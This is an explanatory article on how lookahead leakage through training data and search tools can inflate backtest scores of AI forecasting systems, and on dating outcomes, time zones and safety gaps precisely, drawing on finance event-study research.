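# Dating information precisely to detect lookahead leakage in tests of AI forecasting systems

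## Which dates decide whether a forecasting test is fair?

AI forecasting systems estimate the probability of future events, such as a bill passing or a rocket reaching orbit. They usually combine a large language model (a program trained on a vast body of text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) with a search tool that fetches news and web pages. Researchers grade these systems much as they grade human forecasters, by asking them questions, recording their probabilities and comparing those with what happened.

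The safest test is a live one, in which researchers record the forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. This rules out leakage, but it is slow. For a US election, an example given in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), the wait can last years. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls live testing the gold standard, but notes that researchers typically use quicker tests because they want to compare new models as they come out.

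The quicker method is the backtest, which uses questions whose outcomes are already known, so researchers can score the answers at once. They pick a past moment, the as-of date, and ask the system to forecast as though that moment were the present. But the system runs today, so information from after the as-of date may reach it. This is called lookahead leakage. When it happens, a good score may mean only that the system had the answer.

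The usual score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast of 0.8 on an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question gets 0.25.

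Evaluators average this score over many questions, and the averages of good forecasters lie close together. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites results from summer 2024 on ForecastBench, a live benchmark. Top human forecasters averaged 0.096, the median forecast of the general public 0.121, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of the time, 0.122. Very little leakage is therefore enough to change the ranking. Suppose a system would have answered 0.5 on ten questions out of a hundred without leakage, but leaks reveal the answers to those ten. Its average improves by 0.025, which equals the gap between the general public and the top forecasters.

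### How the answer gets in

The outcome can leak to the model through its training data or its search tool. If the model learned from text that reports the outcome, it can reproduce the answer without forecasting. The search tool may also return a page from after the as-of date. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), calls the first kind "parametric leakage" (a model's parameters are the numbers that store what it has learned) and the second "feature leakage".

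An evaluator can prevent leakage through the training data by choosing only questions that were still undecided when the model's training data ended. But *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* points out that unrestricted internet access then reintroduces leakage.

Date filters, the obvious fix for search, fail in ways that are easy to miss. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for information on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. They set the as-of date at 11 November 2021 and used Google's filter to limit results to earlier pages. One result was an article from 2016. The article itself contained no later information, but a snippet in the page's list of related stories described a missile launch in December 2023.

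The same problem has turned up elsewhere. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four commercial search services returned in September 2026 for 150 prediction-market questions that were still open. (Prediction markets are sites where people bet on events, so that the price serves as a probability.) When they later reran the same queries with date filters on, the results all but stated the outcome for up to 92% of the questions. The original recordings avoid this problem because anything a search returns while a question is open was knowable at that time, whatever date the page carries.

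### The dates of one question

Lee and colleagues illustrate their terms with a question from the prediction market Polymarket about whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024. They pose it as of 12 December 2023 to a model whose knowledge ends on 30 November 2023. The answer, Yes, came on 14 March 2024. A full check needs more dates, which the table lists in order, giving a condition where the example does not specify a date.

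| Date | What it marks | SpaceX question |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cutoff | End of the model's training data, according to its developer | 30 November 2023 |
| Question opened | Forecasters can start to answer | 12 December 2023 at the latest |
| As-of date | The past moment from which the forecast should date | 12 December 2023 |
| Crowd forecast taken | The evaluator reads off the market price | 12 December 2023, for a fair comparison |
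| Event | The outcome comes about | 14 March 2024 |
| First public report | Earliest public statement that settles the question under its own rules | 14 March 2024, if the news came out at once |
| Resolution time | The platform formally records the answer | At or after the first public report |
| Model release | The developer makes the model available | After the training data ends |
| Latest retrievable document | Newest text that the search tool can in fact return | With ordinary web search, the day of the test |

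Lee and colleagues have a single "resolution date" where the table has the event, the first public report and the resolution time. For a rocket flight that hardly matters. For other questions it does. Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, turned 300 settled questions into a backtest and let the search tool return material up to the day before each recorded resolution date. For a question about a race in Monaco, a report of the race bore the date of that last permitted day. The search tool could return the result without breaking the rule, because the rule counted back from the wrong date. (How to find the right one is the subject of the next section.)

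One date is also not enough to describe where a model's knowledge ends. Paleka and colleagues tested an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that it had no record of a meeting. When they added an instruction giving its cutoff as November 2023, it produced the correct date, 15 November. The meeting was not publicly announced until 8 November. The researchers caution that this result is only suggestive, because the press was already discussing a possible visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

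A model's release date is a firmer boundary than its training cutoff, because the model cannot have learned from text that did not exist when it was released, so long as nobody updates it or its standing instructions afterwards. But using the release date rules out every question from the months between cutoff and release. The choice of date can matter a good deal. For Claude Opus 4.6, Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, uses a training cutoff of August 2025, while Ma and colleagues give the same model an admission date of 4 February 2026 and would exclude any question with an earlier as-of date.

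### The weak condition and the strong condition

There are two different things an evaluator might want from these dates, and people often confuse them.

- **The weak condition:** the model's knowledge and the search tool's reach both end before the first public report. The system has not seen the outcome.
- **The strong condition:** both end by the as-of date. The system forecasts with the information of that day and nothing later.

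The SpaceX question with its original model meets both conditions. A model whose knowledge ends on 29 February 2024 would meet only the weak one. It still has to forecast, because the outcome is two weeks after its cutoff. But the forecast is dated 12 December 2023, and the model has learned from 79 days of later news, which might include test results, licensing decisions or a launch date. A model with the original November cutoff fails in the same way if its search tool returns articles from February.

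This may not matter much if the only aim is to find out whether a model can predict something it has not seen, since the forecast is still a real one with the wrong date. But comparing it with a crowd forecast from the as-of date is unfair, because the crowd did not have those eleven weeks of news.

Suppose the market price on 12 December was 0.60, and the model with the February cutoff answers 0.85. The event happens, so the crowd scores 0.16 and the model 0.0225, a lead of about 0.14 for the model. If the market price had also climbed to 0.85 by the end of February, the model was exactly as accurate as the bettors were at that date, and its entire lead came from news after 12 December.

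Zhang and Stadie (2026) use the weak condition in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, counting a question as clean if it resolves after the model's training cutoff. They score models by how far they improve on a crowd forecast frozen before resolution. The condition suits their purpose of measuring how much memorized outcomes inflate a score. But when the crowd forecast is older than the cutoff, a model can beat it on a "clean" question partly because the model's training data includes later information.

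The age of a crowd forecast makes a large difference. Douven took 208 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, and scored the market's prices at several dates. The questions are the same each time:

| Date of the market price | Market's Brier score |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.230 |
| September 2024 | 0.204 |
| August 2025 | 0.132 |
| Market close | 0.098 |

A model that scored 0.15 on these questions would beat the crowd of September 2024 comfortably and lose to the crowd of August 2025. (Not all of the improvement is better forecasting. By August 2025 about three quarters of the questions had already settled, and a market price on a settled question is close to the answer. At the early end, many of the markets did not exist yet, and Douven had to fill in their opening prices.)

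A mismatch in dates can also disadvantage the model. A market's closing price reflects news right up to resolution, so Douven considers it an unfair benchmark for a model whose knowledge stopped long before. Douven instead compares each model with the market price at that model's own cutoff, and the models still do worse. The comparison is cleanest for the four models with a September 2024 cutoff, because only 27 of the 208 questions had settled by then. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 1.61 to 1.91 times the market's.

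Ma and colleagues enforce the strong condition by using a question to test a model only if the model's cutoff is no later than the as-of date and the as-of date is before the resolution time. The latest cutoff they assign to any model is 10 March 2026 and the earliest as-of date is 11 March, so all 300 questions qualify for every model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) applies the same idea to search and cuts off the permitted information on the day the forecasts were due.

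The Monaco question passes this rule too, and the answer was nevertheless available. So the name "strong" is a little misleading: meeting the strong condition guarantees the weak one only if the as-of date itself comes before the first public report. The order to check is

end of model knowledge and of search ≤ as-of date < first public report

with the crowd forecast taken on the as-of date. The resolution time does not appear in it at all.

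### What event studies do with dates

Finance researchers have had to date public information carefully for decades because they use event studies, which measure how much a piece of news moved a share's price. The researcher identifies the day of the announcement, picks a window of days around it, and estimates the return the share would have earned without the news, usually from its past relation to the market as a whole. Subtracting this estimate from the actual return gives the abnormal return, which is the measured effect of the news. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, applies this method to 600 quarterly earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. On the day of the announcement, shares of companies that clearly beat analysts' forecasts returned 0.965% more than expected, and shares of companies that clearly fell short returned 0.679% less. If the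 date is wrong, the window may miss the reaction altogether. A vague date makes the reaction harder to detect. In MacKinlay's calculation for 50 companies and a true effect of 1%, a standard test detects the effect 94% of the time with daily returns and 12% of the time with monthly ones.

Three practices from event studies carry over to forecasting tests, although an event study needs the announcement inside its window and a backtest has to keep it out. First, researchers use precise timestamps. Part of the reaction in MacKinlay's data shows up a day late, probably because some companies reported after the stock market had closed. Second, they check the period before the announcement for signs that the news was already getting out. In the same data, shares of the companies with good news had gained about 1% more than expected over the preceding 20 days. Third, they take special care with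 announcements that fall close together, since share prices that react in the same days do not provide independent evidence.

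## When did the answer become public?

Finance researchers usually take event-study dates from commercial databases such as Compustat or I/B/E/S, which collect companies' results and analysts' opinions. When some researchers checked these dates against other records, they found errors large enough to reverse earlier conclusions.

Researchers often misdate the market's reaction to earnings announced after the stock market closes. Berkman and Truong found in *Event Day 0?* (2009) that after-hours announcements made up more than 40% of the total by then, and that share prices and trading volumes reacted to them one trading day after the date in the database. A researcher who measures only the recorded day misses these reactions and so underestimates the average effect of earnings news.

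An error of a few hours can make an effect vanish altogether. I/B/E/S also records the minute at which analysts raise or lower their recommendation of a share. Earlier researchers, using these times, had found almost no price reaction in the half hour around a change. They concluded that analysts merely follow news that has already moved the price. Bradley, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Are analysts’ recommendations informative?*, compared the recorded times with those on three newswire services. They checked 3,993 changes that I/B/E/S had placed within trading hours, for 537 companies on the New York Stock Exchange between 2002 and 2007. They found newswire stories for about 14% of the changes. In 56% of those cases (305 changes) the newswire was earlier, by 2.4 hours on average. Moving the half-hour window to the newswire time changed the result completely:

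| Source of the time | Return after an upgrade | Return after a downgrade |
|---|---|---|
| I/B/E/S | −0.07% | −0.09% |
| Newswire | 1.83% | −2.10% |

The analysts had been informative all along, but the window opened after the price had moved. This happened partly because I/B/E/S relied heavily on batches of files from brokers early in the period. It recorded when each file arrived, which could be well after the broker had published the change.

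Hoechle, Schaub and Schmid found in *Time Stamp Errors and the Stock Price Reaction* that delayed dates in the same database also exaggerate how much the price moves before an announcement, because the real announcement often falls in the period counted as "before". Testing whether news leaked early therefore requires the correct announcement date.

The meaning of "public" is not always obvious either. Directors and other insiders of American companies report trades in their own company's shares on Form 4, which the US markets regulator, the SEC, posts on its website. *Run EDGAR Run* (Rogers, Skinner and Zechman, 2017) found that most of the filings in its sample reached paying subscribers to a direct feed before they reached the website. Alpha Architect's 2015 summary of an early version of the study, also titled *Run EDGAR Run*, gives the figure as 57% of 4,782 filings. On average, a filing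 reached subscribers 30 seconds after the SEC accepted it and the website after 40 seconds.

Prices began to move about 30 seconds before the website posting. Where subscribers had no head start, most of the reaction came exactly at the posting, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How high-frequency traders get an edge*. So a researcher who counted from the website posting would have mistaken some traders' response to the filing for anticipation of it. (The SEC has since changed the system so that the website comes first, as the SEC's *EDGAR Public Dissemination Service (PDS) System* (2015) explains.)

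Sometimes nobody can recover the exact time. If the only record of an announcement is the next morning's newspaper, traders may or may not have heard the news before the market closed the previous day. Researchers usually handle this by measuring the price reaction over both days. This adds some ordinary trading to the measurement and makes a small effect harder to detect, but it avoids missing the reaction. In *Investigating security-price performance in the presence of event-date uncertainty*, Ball and Torous (1988) compared this approach with a more elaborate method that treats the event date as random. The simpler approach performed well with a two-day event period.

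### Which way to err

A backtest needs a different remedy, because the system must not have access to the announcement. An evaluator who is unsure when the answer became public should assume the earliest possible time and give the system only information published before then.

Dating the answer too late is worse than dating it too early. If the recorded date is too late, reports of the outcome can be included as background information, and the system can copy the answer from them. A date that is too early only leads the evaluator to discard some valid questions or withhold a few hours of legitimate news. The times in I/B/E/S were too late because they marked when a record arrived, not when investors could learn the news. Resolution times on forecasting platforms have the same defect.

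### Why the resolution time comes late

On Polymarket, a market on a real-world event does not resolve automatically when the event happens. Polymarket describes the procedure as follows:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. A proposer who is wrong, or too early, loses it.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market resolves.
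3. If someone does, there is a new proposal, which is again open to dispute.
4. After another dispute, the parties have 24 to 48 hours to submit evidence. Then the holders of a digital token vote for about 48 hours. The token belongs to UMA, the blockchain service that handles the procedure.

Without a dispute this takes about two hours from the proposal. With disputes it takes four to six days.

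The delay varies, so an evaluator cannot correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. The dispute period starts only when someone proposes an answer, and proposers have a reason to wait because they could lose their bond. The length of the period also varies. UMA gives 15 minutes as an example for a sports result, but reviewers can extend the period without a fixed limit for a complex geopolitical question. If a proposal is ruled too early, the market stays open and the procedure starts again.

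Suppose a news agency reports a ceasefire at 09:00 on a Monday. An hour later someone proposes resolving the market to Yes, but after two disputes it doesn't resolve until Saturday. If an evaluator lets the search tool return everything published through Friday, the day before resolution, the forecasting system can read more than four and a half days of articles about the ceasefire.

Working in whole days can cause trouble even when a market is undisputed. If a report comes out at 23:00 and the market resolves at 02:00 the next morning, the report is dated the day before resolution, as the Monaco race report was in the backtest by Ma and colleagues.

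### Dating 208 events by their first reports

*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) studies how far ahead Polymarket prices move towards events such as military strikes and ceasefires, which required finding the hour at which each of a large number of events became public. The paper dates each event by the first report on the web that met the market's resolution rule. It does not use the resolution time, because that depends on the procedure above.

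They started from 3,686 markets on geopolitical conflicts and kept those that had resolved Yes and that a single report could settle. They treated all markets settled by the same occurrence as one event. They then excluded events scheduled in advance and several other kinds, such as elections. This left 256 events that needed to be dated.

An AI agent with web search made two independent searches for the first report of each event. It returned every report it had opened, with the time shown on the page, the time zone and the basis for the time. When the two searches disagreed, the agent was given both answers in a third search and either chose one or looked for an earlier report. The researchers also checked the results by hand for the first 200 events searched.

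They then dropped the 47 events whose times still differed by more than six hours or conflicted with the market's own record (for example, when the supposed first report came after the market had resolved). They dropped one more because its question asked whether something would not happen. This left 208 events in 354 markets.

The agent's instructions would serve equally well for someone dating questions by hand:

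- **Publication and event are separate times.** A morning article may mention that strikes began at 22:40 the night before. That is when the event happened, but the public learned of it only when a report came out.
- **The report has to meet the rule.** News that someone has launched missiles does not settle a question about whether missiles entered Israeli airspace. Nor does an announcement of talks settle whether the two sides met in person.
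- **The original statement is usually earlier than the news story.** If an article mentions that a minister "announced" something, the minister's own post or broadcast probably came first, perhaps in another language.
- **Pages change.** If a news site has updated an article, the evaluator has to find out whether the decisive sentence was in the first version.

For about half of the events, the two searches gave times within five minutes of each other. As a further check on the dates' accuracy, Fan and colleagues used them to work out how each market should have resolved, based on whether the first report came before the deadline. Their results matched Polymarket's in 345 of 351 markets, or 98%.

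The match is good evidence that the agent found the right events, but only weak evidence that it found the right hour. A date that is five hours late still gives the right outcome unless a deadline falls within those five hours.

Market prices allow a closer check. For each contract that resolved Yes, Fan and colleagues define a price-implied time as the moment when its price first reaches 0.95 and never afterwards falls below 0.9. This time differed from that of the first report by a median of two minutes. But in 157 of 353 markets the price-implied time came first, by a median of three hours. So in roughly a fifth of all the markets, traders were nearly certain at least three hours before the earliest report that the searches found.

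The searches may have missed earlier reports, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. Traders may also have relied on private information or on news that did not quite meet the rule. In each case, the safe course for a backtest is to use the price-implied time if it is earlier. This method works only for Yes outcomes in markets with regular trading. When an event is easy to predict, the price can also reach 0.95 long before there is anything to report, and the evaluator would then discard good questions.

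These events were also relatively easy to date, because each had a clear moment and a single report could settle it. The researchers still had to drop almost a fifth of the 256 they searched. Typical benchmark questions may be harder to date. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar procedure to a broader set of questions written by AI models. One agent answered each question and recorded when sufficient evidence had appeared, and another checked that time against public sources. People then reviewed a sample and found that 96.9% of the answers were right and 95.7% of those had the right date, so about 7% of the sampled questions had a wrong answer or a wrong date.

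### What the market expected one day earlier

With the events dated, Fan and colleagues could measure what traders had expected beforehand. They took the most heavily traded contract for each event and counted the price as right if it was at least 0.5. One day before the first report, it was right for 109 of the 193 geopolitical events that had a contract trading, or 56%. They compared this with 51 interest-rate decisions by central banks, whose announcement times are known in advance, and found that the price one day ahead was right for all of them.

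The next table repeats the calculation at several points in time. The right-hand column covers only the 126 events for which the searches agreed to within six minutes.

| Time before the first report | All dated events | Events with closely matching searches |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 43% | 47% |
| 1 day | 56% | 61% |
| 6 hours | 64% | 67% |
| 1 minute | 78% | 75% |

In the full set, the share rises by 14 percentage points during the last six hours, compared with only 8 points among the events with the most reliable dates. The difference suggests that part of the late rise comes from traders reacting to reports that the searches missed, rather than from foresight. Late times in I/B/E/S similarly made analysts seem to follow the price. The comparison is imperfect because events that are easy to date may differ in other ways too.

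Expectations also varied by type of event. One day ahead, the median price was 0.97 for talks, meetings and calls, but only 0.32 for both military strikes and ceasefires. Dating an answer too late therefore does the most harm on questions about sudden events, where the crowd is often far from the answer and a leak can greatly improve a forecast.

The American strike on Iran on 28 February 2026 is an extreme case. One day earlier, the contract for a strike by 28 February traded at 0.07, which gives the crowd a Brier score of (0.07 − 1)² = 0.86. A system that found a report of the strike and answered 0.95 would score 0.0025. In a test of 100 questions, this one leak would improve the system's average by almost 0.009 relative to the crowd, which is about a third of the gap between the general public and top forecasters on ForecastBench.

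Traders had not thought a strike unlikely in general. A week before it happened, the contract for 28 February stood at 0.20, but the one for 31 December stood at 0.75. Fan and colleagues use such sets of deadlines to separate whether an event will happen from when. The price for the latest deadline is the probability that it happens at all within the period. Dividing an earlier deadline's price by it gives the probability that the event comes by the earlier date, if it comes:

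0.20 / 0.75 ≈ 0.27

They did this for 282 sets of contracts, day by day, and scored the two parts separately with a logarithmic score, which measures information in bits. Compared with simple reference forecasts, prices carried 0.25 bits a day about whether the event would happen and only 0.04 bits about when. Only about an eighth of the information therefore concerned timing. (The timing figure is uncertain, and its margin of error includes zero.)

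Fan and colleagues also looked for traders who knew more about the timing of events than market prices reflected. A small group of large accounts earned most of the profit from bets on timing. But once the researchers controlled for current prices, no group's purchases over the previous 24 hours helped predict whether an event would happen within one or three days. That test is too coarse to rule out informed trading in the last few hours before an event.

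In backtests, the crowd's weak grasp of timing matters most on questions with a deadline, such as "Will this happen by Friday?". A leaked article that reveals only the date of the event gives a system the information the crowd lacks, so the system can beat the crowd by a wide margin without judging the underlying conflict any better.

### Dates without times

Many sources give a day but no hour. The evaluator should then treat the day as an interval and assume the worst on both sides. The answer counts as public from the first moment of its day, while a background document counts as written at the last moment of its own. The document is safe only if

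latest possible time of the document < earliest possible time of the answer

In the backtest's version of the two-day window, if the first report is dated 14 March, a document from 13 March passes and one from 14 March fails, even if it came out hours before the news.

The rule assumes that both dates use the same time zone. If the evaluator does not know which zone a date refers to, the interval is 50 hours long. A calendar date begins in the easternmost time zone, 14 hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and ends in the westernmost, 12 hours behind UTC.

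### Time zones

Even when the hour of an event is known, a time zone mismatch can put it on the wrong day. For example, a question might ask whether a governor will sign a bill by the end of January, New York time. If the governor signs at 20:00 on 31 January, the answer is Yes. But the signing falls at 01:00 on 1 February in UTC, so an evaluator who compares the UTC date with the deadline will record No.

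The same error can also let the answer through the search filter. Suppose the evaluator dates the first report 1 February and limits the search tool to pages dated 31 January or earlier. A New York newspaper that covered the signing that evening dates its article 31 January, so the article passes the filter.

The remedy is to convert every time to UTC, including the deadline, and to keep the original time and zone next to it so that others can check the conversion. Screenshots of social media posts need particular care because, according to the instructions in Fan and colleagues' study, they often show the local time of whoever took the screenshot, without the time zone.

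### When the answer is No

Fan and colleagues report that 74% of the Yes/No markets on Polymarket that had settled by September 2026 ended in No. Their dating method does not work for the No markets, because usually nobody reports that something has failed to happen.

A No answer usually becomes final at the deadline, in the time zone given in the question's rules, and the evaluator should use that moment as the time the answer became public. One of the Iran contracts was on whether a strike would happen by 31 January. Its price reached 0.78 on 14 January, but no strike happened, so the answer became public at the end of 31 January.

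Sometimes an event makes Yes impossible before the question's deadline. If a question asks whether a certain candidate will win an election in November and the candidate withdraws in August, the answer is public in August. The evaluator should then date the answer to the first report of the withdrawal. Evaluators need to search for such cases deliberately, because a table of deadlines and outcomes does not show them.

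Some resolution rules also count an event that happened before the deadline but came to light afterwards. Under these rules, a No is not quite certain when the deadline passes. The deadline is still the better date to use, because it errs on the early side.

The weak condition, which requires only that the system's information end before the answer is public, prevents very little leakage on questions whose answer turns out to be No. Suppose a question asks on 1 January whether parliament will pass a law by 31 December, and parliament does not. A model whose knowledge ends on 30 December meets the weak condition, because the answer is not yet final. But its training data cover almost the whole year, so it can safely give a probability of 0.01 without any forecasting skill. For these questions the evaluator needs the strong condition, which rules this model out.

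### Figures that change after publication

Revisions to government statistics can change the answer to a question. If a quarter's economic growth is first estimated at 1.9% and later revised to 2.1%, the answer to "Was growth above 2%?" changes from No to Yes. Unless the question's rules name a later figure, the evaluator should use the first release and its publication time. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) follows this practice in a test of estimates of American growth and inflation from 2012 to 2024, scoring each one against the first published figure.

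Background data can also leak later revisions. A forecaster in May 2015 had the employment figures as they stood that month, whereas a table downloaded today includes later corrections. Arunkumar and colleagues avoid this by using an archive at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which keeps every "vintage" of a statistic, meaning the whole series as it stood at a given time. Each of their forecasts uses a single monthly vintage, which they date to the last day of its month because every figure in it was public by then. This applies the interval rule by giving background information the latest possible date.

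Official documents should also be dated by their release. Since 2005, the committee that sets American interest rates has published its minutes about three weeks after each meeting, and Arunkumar and colleagues date the minutes by their release. An evaluator who dated them by the meeting would give a forecasting system the minutes about three weeks before the public could read them.

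## How much of the answer was out before the announcement?

Prices often move before an announcement, so even its exact date can be too late to mark when the information first got out. Researchers who run event studies therefore start measuring well before the announcement. Takeovers are the classic case, because lawyers, bankers and financial printers know about a merger before the public does, and the target's share price usually jumps when the news comes out.

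Keown and Pinkerton (1981), in *Merger Announcements and Insider Trading Activity*, followed the shares of 194 American takeover targets between 1975 and 1978. They wrote to each company to ask when the merger first became public. When estimating normal returns, they left out the last 25 trading days before the announcement, so that early trading on the news could not distort the estimate. The abnormal returns, averaged over all the companies, built up like this:

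| Trading day | Abnormal return that day | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 25 days before | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 10 days before | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| 5 days before | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| 1 day before | 2.6% | 13.3% |
| Announcement | 12.0% | 25.3% |
| 1 day after | 1.4% | 26.7% |

About half of the rise came before the announcement, so a researcher who counted only the announcement day would miss more than half of the effect. Trading volume in the week before the announcement was on average 247% higher than three months earlier. Directors, officers and large shareholders, who must report their trades, did not cause this, since at 76% of the companies they neither bought nor sold on the open market in the month before.

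For economic statistics, prices start to move much closer to the announcement. *Price Drift Before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues, 2019) examines stock and bond futures around 30 regular American releases, such as retail sales and home sales, from 2008 to early 2014. Twenty of the releases moved markets. For nine of those, prices began to move in the right direction about 30 minutes early, and this early movement made up about 40% of the total adjustment on average.

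Some earlier researchers found no movement before the announcement, but they had looked at only the last ten minutes or at ten-second steps too short to show a gradual move. They may also have been right about the years they studied, because Kurov and colleagues found hardly any early movement between 2003 and 2007.

The first news on a subject moves a price more than later news of the same quality, so the 40% does not mean that 40% of the information was out. In an example from Kurov and colleagues, an early signal with half the precision of the official figure and two thirds of its surprise moves the price just as much. A fairly weak early signal can therefore help a forecaster a great deal.

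### Leaks, skill and payment for risk

A price move before an announcement does not prove that somebody leaked the news. Traders may have forecast the news well, or prices may have moved for a reason unrelated to the announcement's content.

The case for leaks is strongest when trading anticipates an announcement only after some people have been given early access to it. Before publishing an interest-rate decision, the Federal Reserve gave it to journalists in a closed room, an arrangement known as a lockup. In *Can information be locked up?*, Bernile, Hu and Tang (2016) examined trading around these decisions from 1997 to 2013. When a decision was going to surprise the market, orders during the lockup tended to be in the direction of the surprise. This pattern did not appear in the 30 minutes before the lockup, or during lockups for employment, inflation and GDP figures. The researchers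 could not identify how the information got out, and they acknowledge that skilled forecasters might have chosen to trade during the lockup.

In *Informed Options Trading prior to M&A Announcements*, Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam (2013) found unusually heavy trading in options (contracts whose value depends on a later share price) before about a quarter of takeover deals. They argue that neither rumours nor the predictability of the deals explains the trading.

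The evidence from economic releases is more mixed. Kurov and colleagues found that prices moved early for five of the seven market-moving releases from organisations outside the strict federal secrecy rules, but for only four of the thirteen under those rules. The difference suggests leakage, though two of the five were surveys of purchasing managers that nobody sent to journalists in advance. Traders might have run their own surveys, and the researchers show that private data can predict some of the surprises.

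Prices can also drift before an announcement without seeming to reflect any news. In *The Pre-FOMC Announcement Drift*, Lucca and Moench (2011) found that since 1994 the S&P 500 had risen by an average of 0.49% in the 24 hours before scheduled Federal Reserve announcements. The size of the rise was unrelated to the surprise in the decision that followed, so nobody could have inferred the decision from it. Lucca and Moench find their data hard to reconcile with the explanation that investors demand extra return for holding shares at a risky time, because the important news arrives with the announcement itself, and the average return from then until the market closes is about zero. In an update, Lucca and Moench (2018) found that large returns had continued only around meetings with a press conference.

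To tell whether an early move contained part of the answer, a researcher has to check whether its direction matched the outcome of each announcement. The moves before the nine economic releases pass this check, but the rise before Federal Reserve decisions does not. A move that passes could still come from good forecasting rather than a leak.

### What an early move means for a backtest

In a backtest, how parts of the answer got out matters less than whether the forecasting system had them and whether they were out by the as-of date.

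Suppose a company announces a takeover on 30 April and the as-of date is 1 March. A model with a knowledge cutoff of 25 April meets the weak condition, but its training data may include reports of rumoured talks and a sharp rise in the share price. If these date from after 1 March, they are lookahead leakage.

If the as-of date is moved to 25 April, the rumours become legitimate background, since any forecaster could have read them that day. But the question may then be so easy that it doesn't distinguish a good forecaster from a careful reader.

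How early the answer gets out depends on the kind of event. Before a sudden event, such as a military strike, there may be little to find until the last hours. In that case, cutting off the system's information shortly before the first public report removes most of the leakage.

Scheduled decisions are different, because traders often know what to expect, as they did with the interest-rate decisions on Polymarket. A gap of a few days would not make such questions much harder. Federal Reserve officials stop discussing policy in public during the week before a meeting, as Lucca and Moench explain, so any guidance they have given is already public by then.

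### Outcomes settled by degrees

Some outcomes, such as monthly averages, vote counts and season totals, become known piece by piece, so most of the answer can be public long before the final figure is published.

Suppose a question asks whether a city's average temperature in June will exceed 20.0°C. Daily temperatures there normally average 20°C in June, with a standard deviation of 3°C, and each day is independent of the others. Before the month begins, the right forecast is 0.5.

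If the as-of date is the end of 25 June, the weather service has published 25 of the 30 readings. Those 25 average 20.6°C.

1. The readings so far add up to 25 × 20.6 = 515.
2. A monthly average of 20.0 requires a total of 30 × 20.0 = 600.
3. The last five days must therefore add more than 85, which means averaging more than 17.0°C.

That is 3°C below normal. The standard deviation of a five-day average is 3/√5 ≈ 1.34°C, so the last five days would have to fall 2.24 standard deviations short. The probability of that is about 0.013, and the right forecast is 0.987. Its expected Brier score is 0.987 × 0.013 ≈ 0.013, compared with 0.25 at the start of the month. Anyone with a calculator could match it. (Real weather comes in warm and cold spells, so the true probability would be somewhat less extreme.)

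This question passes the date checks because the as-of date comes before both the final reading and the published average. Moving the as-of date to three days before the month's end would still leave 27 readings public. The evaluator should instead place the gap before the first day of the period being measured. Alternatively, the evaluator could keep the late as-of date and compare the system with the simple calculation above, giving it credit only for improving on that calculation.

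With vote counts and season totals, the answer can become certain before anyone declares it. If a candidate leads by 60,000 votes and only 50,000 ballots remain, that candidate has won, even if officials take another week to certify the result. A question on whether a footballer will score at least 30 goals in a season is settled by the thirtieth goal, which may come in March. The evaluator should date the answer to the first report of the count that made it certain.

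### Leaving a gap

The simplest remedy is to require some distance between the as-of date and the answer:

as-of date + gap ≤ first public report

For outcomes that are settled gradually, the start of the measured period replaces the date of the first public report. This gap is in addition to any safety margin for uncertain model cutoffs, which the next section covers.

The gap to allow before an announcement depends on the type of question. In the merger data, the early rise was statistically detectable up to 12 trading days ahead, or about two and a half weeks, whereas for economic releases half an hour was enough. An evaluator can estimate the gap from market prices around past events of the same type. This involves aligning the prices by the time of the first public report and finding when they start to move towards the outcome. Looking back further than seems necessary helps, because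 a ten-minute window would miss a movement that started half an hour before the release.

Requiring a wide gap makes the set of questions smaller and changes which kinds it contains. A gap of five weeks excludes every question that opened less than five weeks before its answer. The filtering for CruxBench gives an idea of how many questions such a requirement can remove. When Dai and colleagues required Polymarket markets to last at least 60 days, the candidates fell from 23,111 to 3,009. Together with the other filters, this left 293 questions from an initial 108,101 markets.

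The questions that remain are also harder, just as Polymarket prices were less often right a week before geopolitical events than a day before. The same system will probably score worse when tested with a week's gap than with a day's, so evaluators should report scores separately for each gap and compare systems only at the same gap.

### Screening out questions that were nearly settled

An evaluator can also set aside questions where the crowd forecast was already close to 0 or 1 on the as-of date. This filter catches widely expected decisions, which a gap does not. Dai and colleagues use a version of it, dropping any period in which a market's price stayed within 0.1 of 0 or 1.

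Nearly settled questions improve average scores and shrink the differences between systems. Suppose 40 of 100 questions are almost decided, and every system scores 0.005 on them, where lower is better. On the other 60, one system scores 0.20 and another 0.18. Their overall averages are 0.122 and 0.110, a difference of 0.012, compared with 0.020 on the questions that required forecasting.

But dropping the nearly settled questions also discards those with surprising outcomes. A screen that removed prices below 0.1 would have excluded the question about the American strike on Iran, which traders had priced at 0.07 the day before. It would also hide whether a system is overconfident when it gives extreme probabilities. Reporting the nearly settled questions as a separate group avoids both problems.

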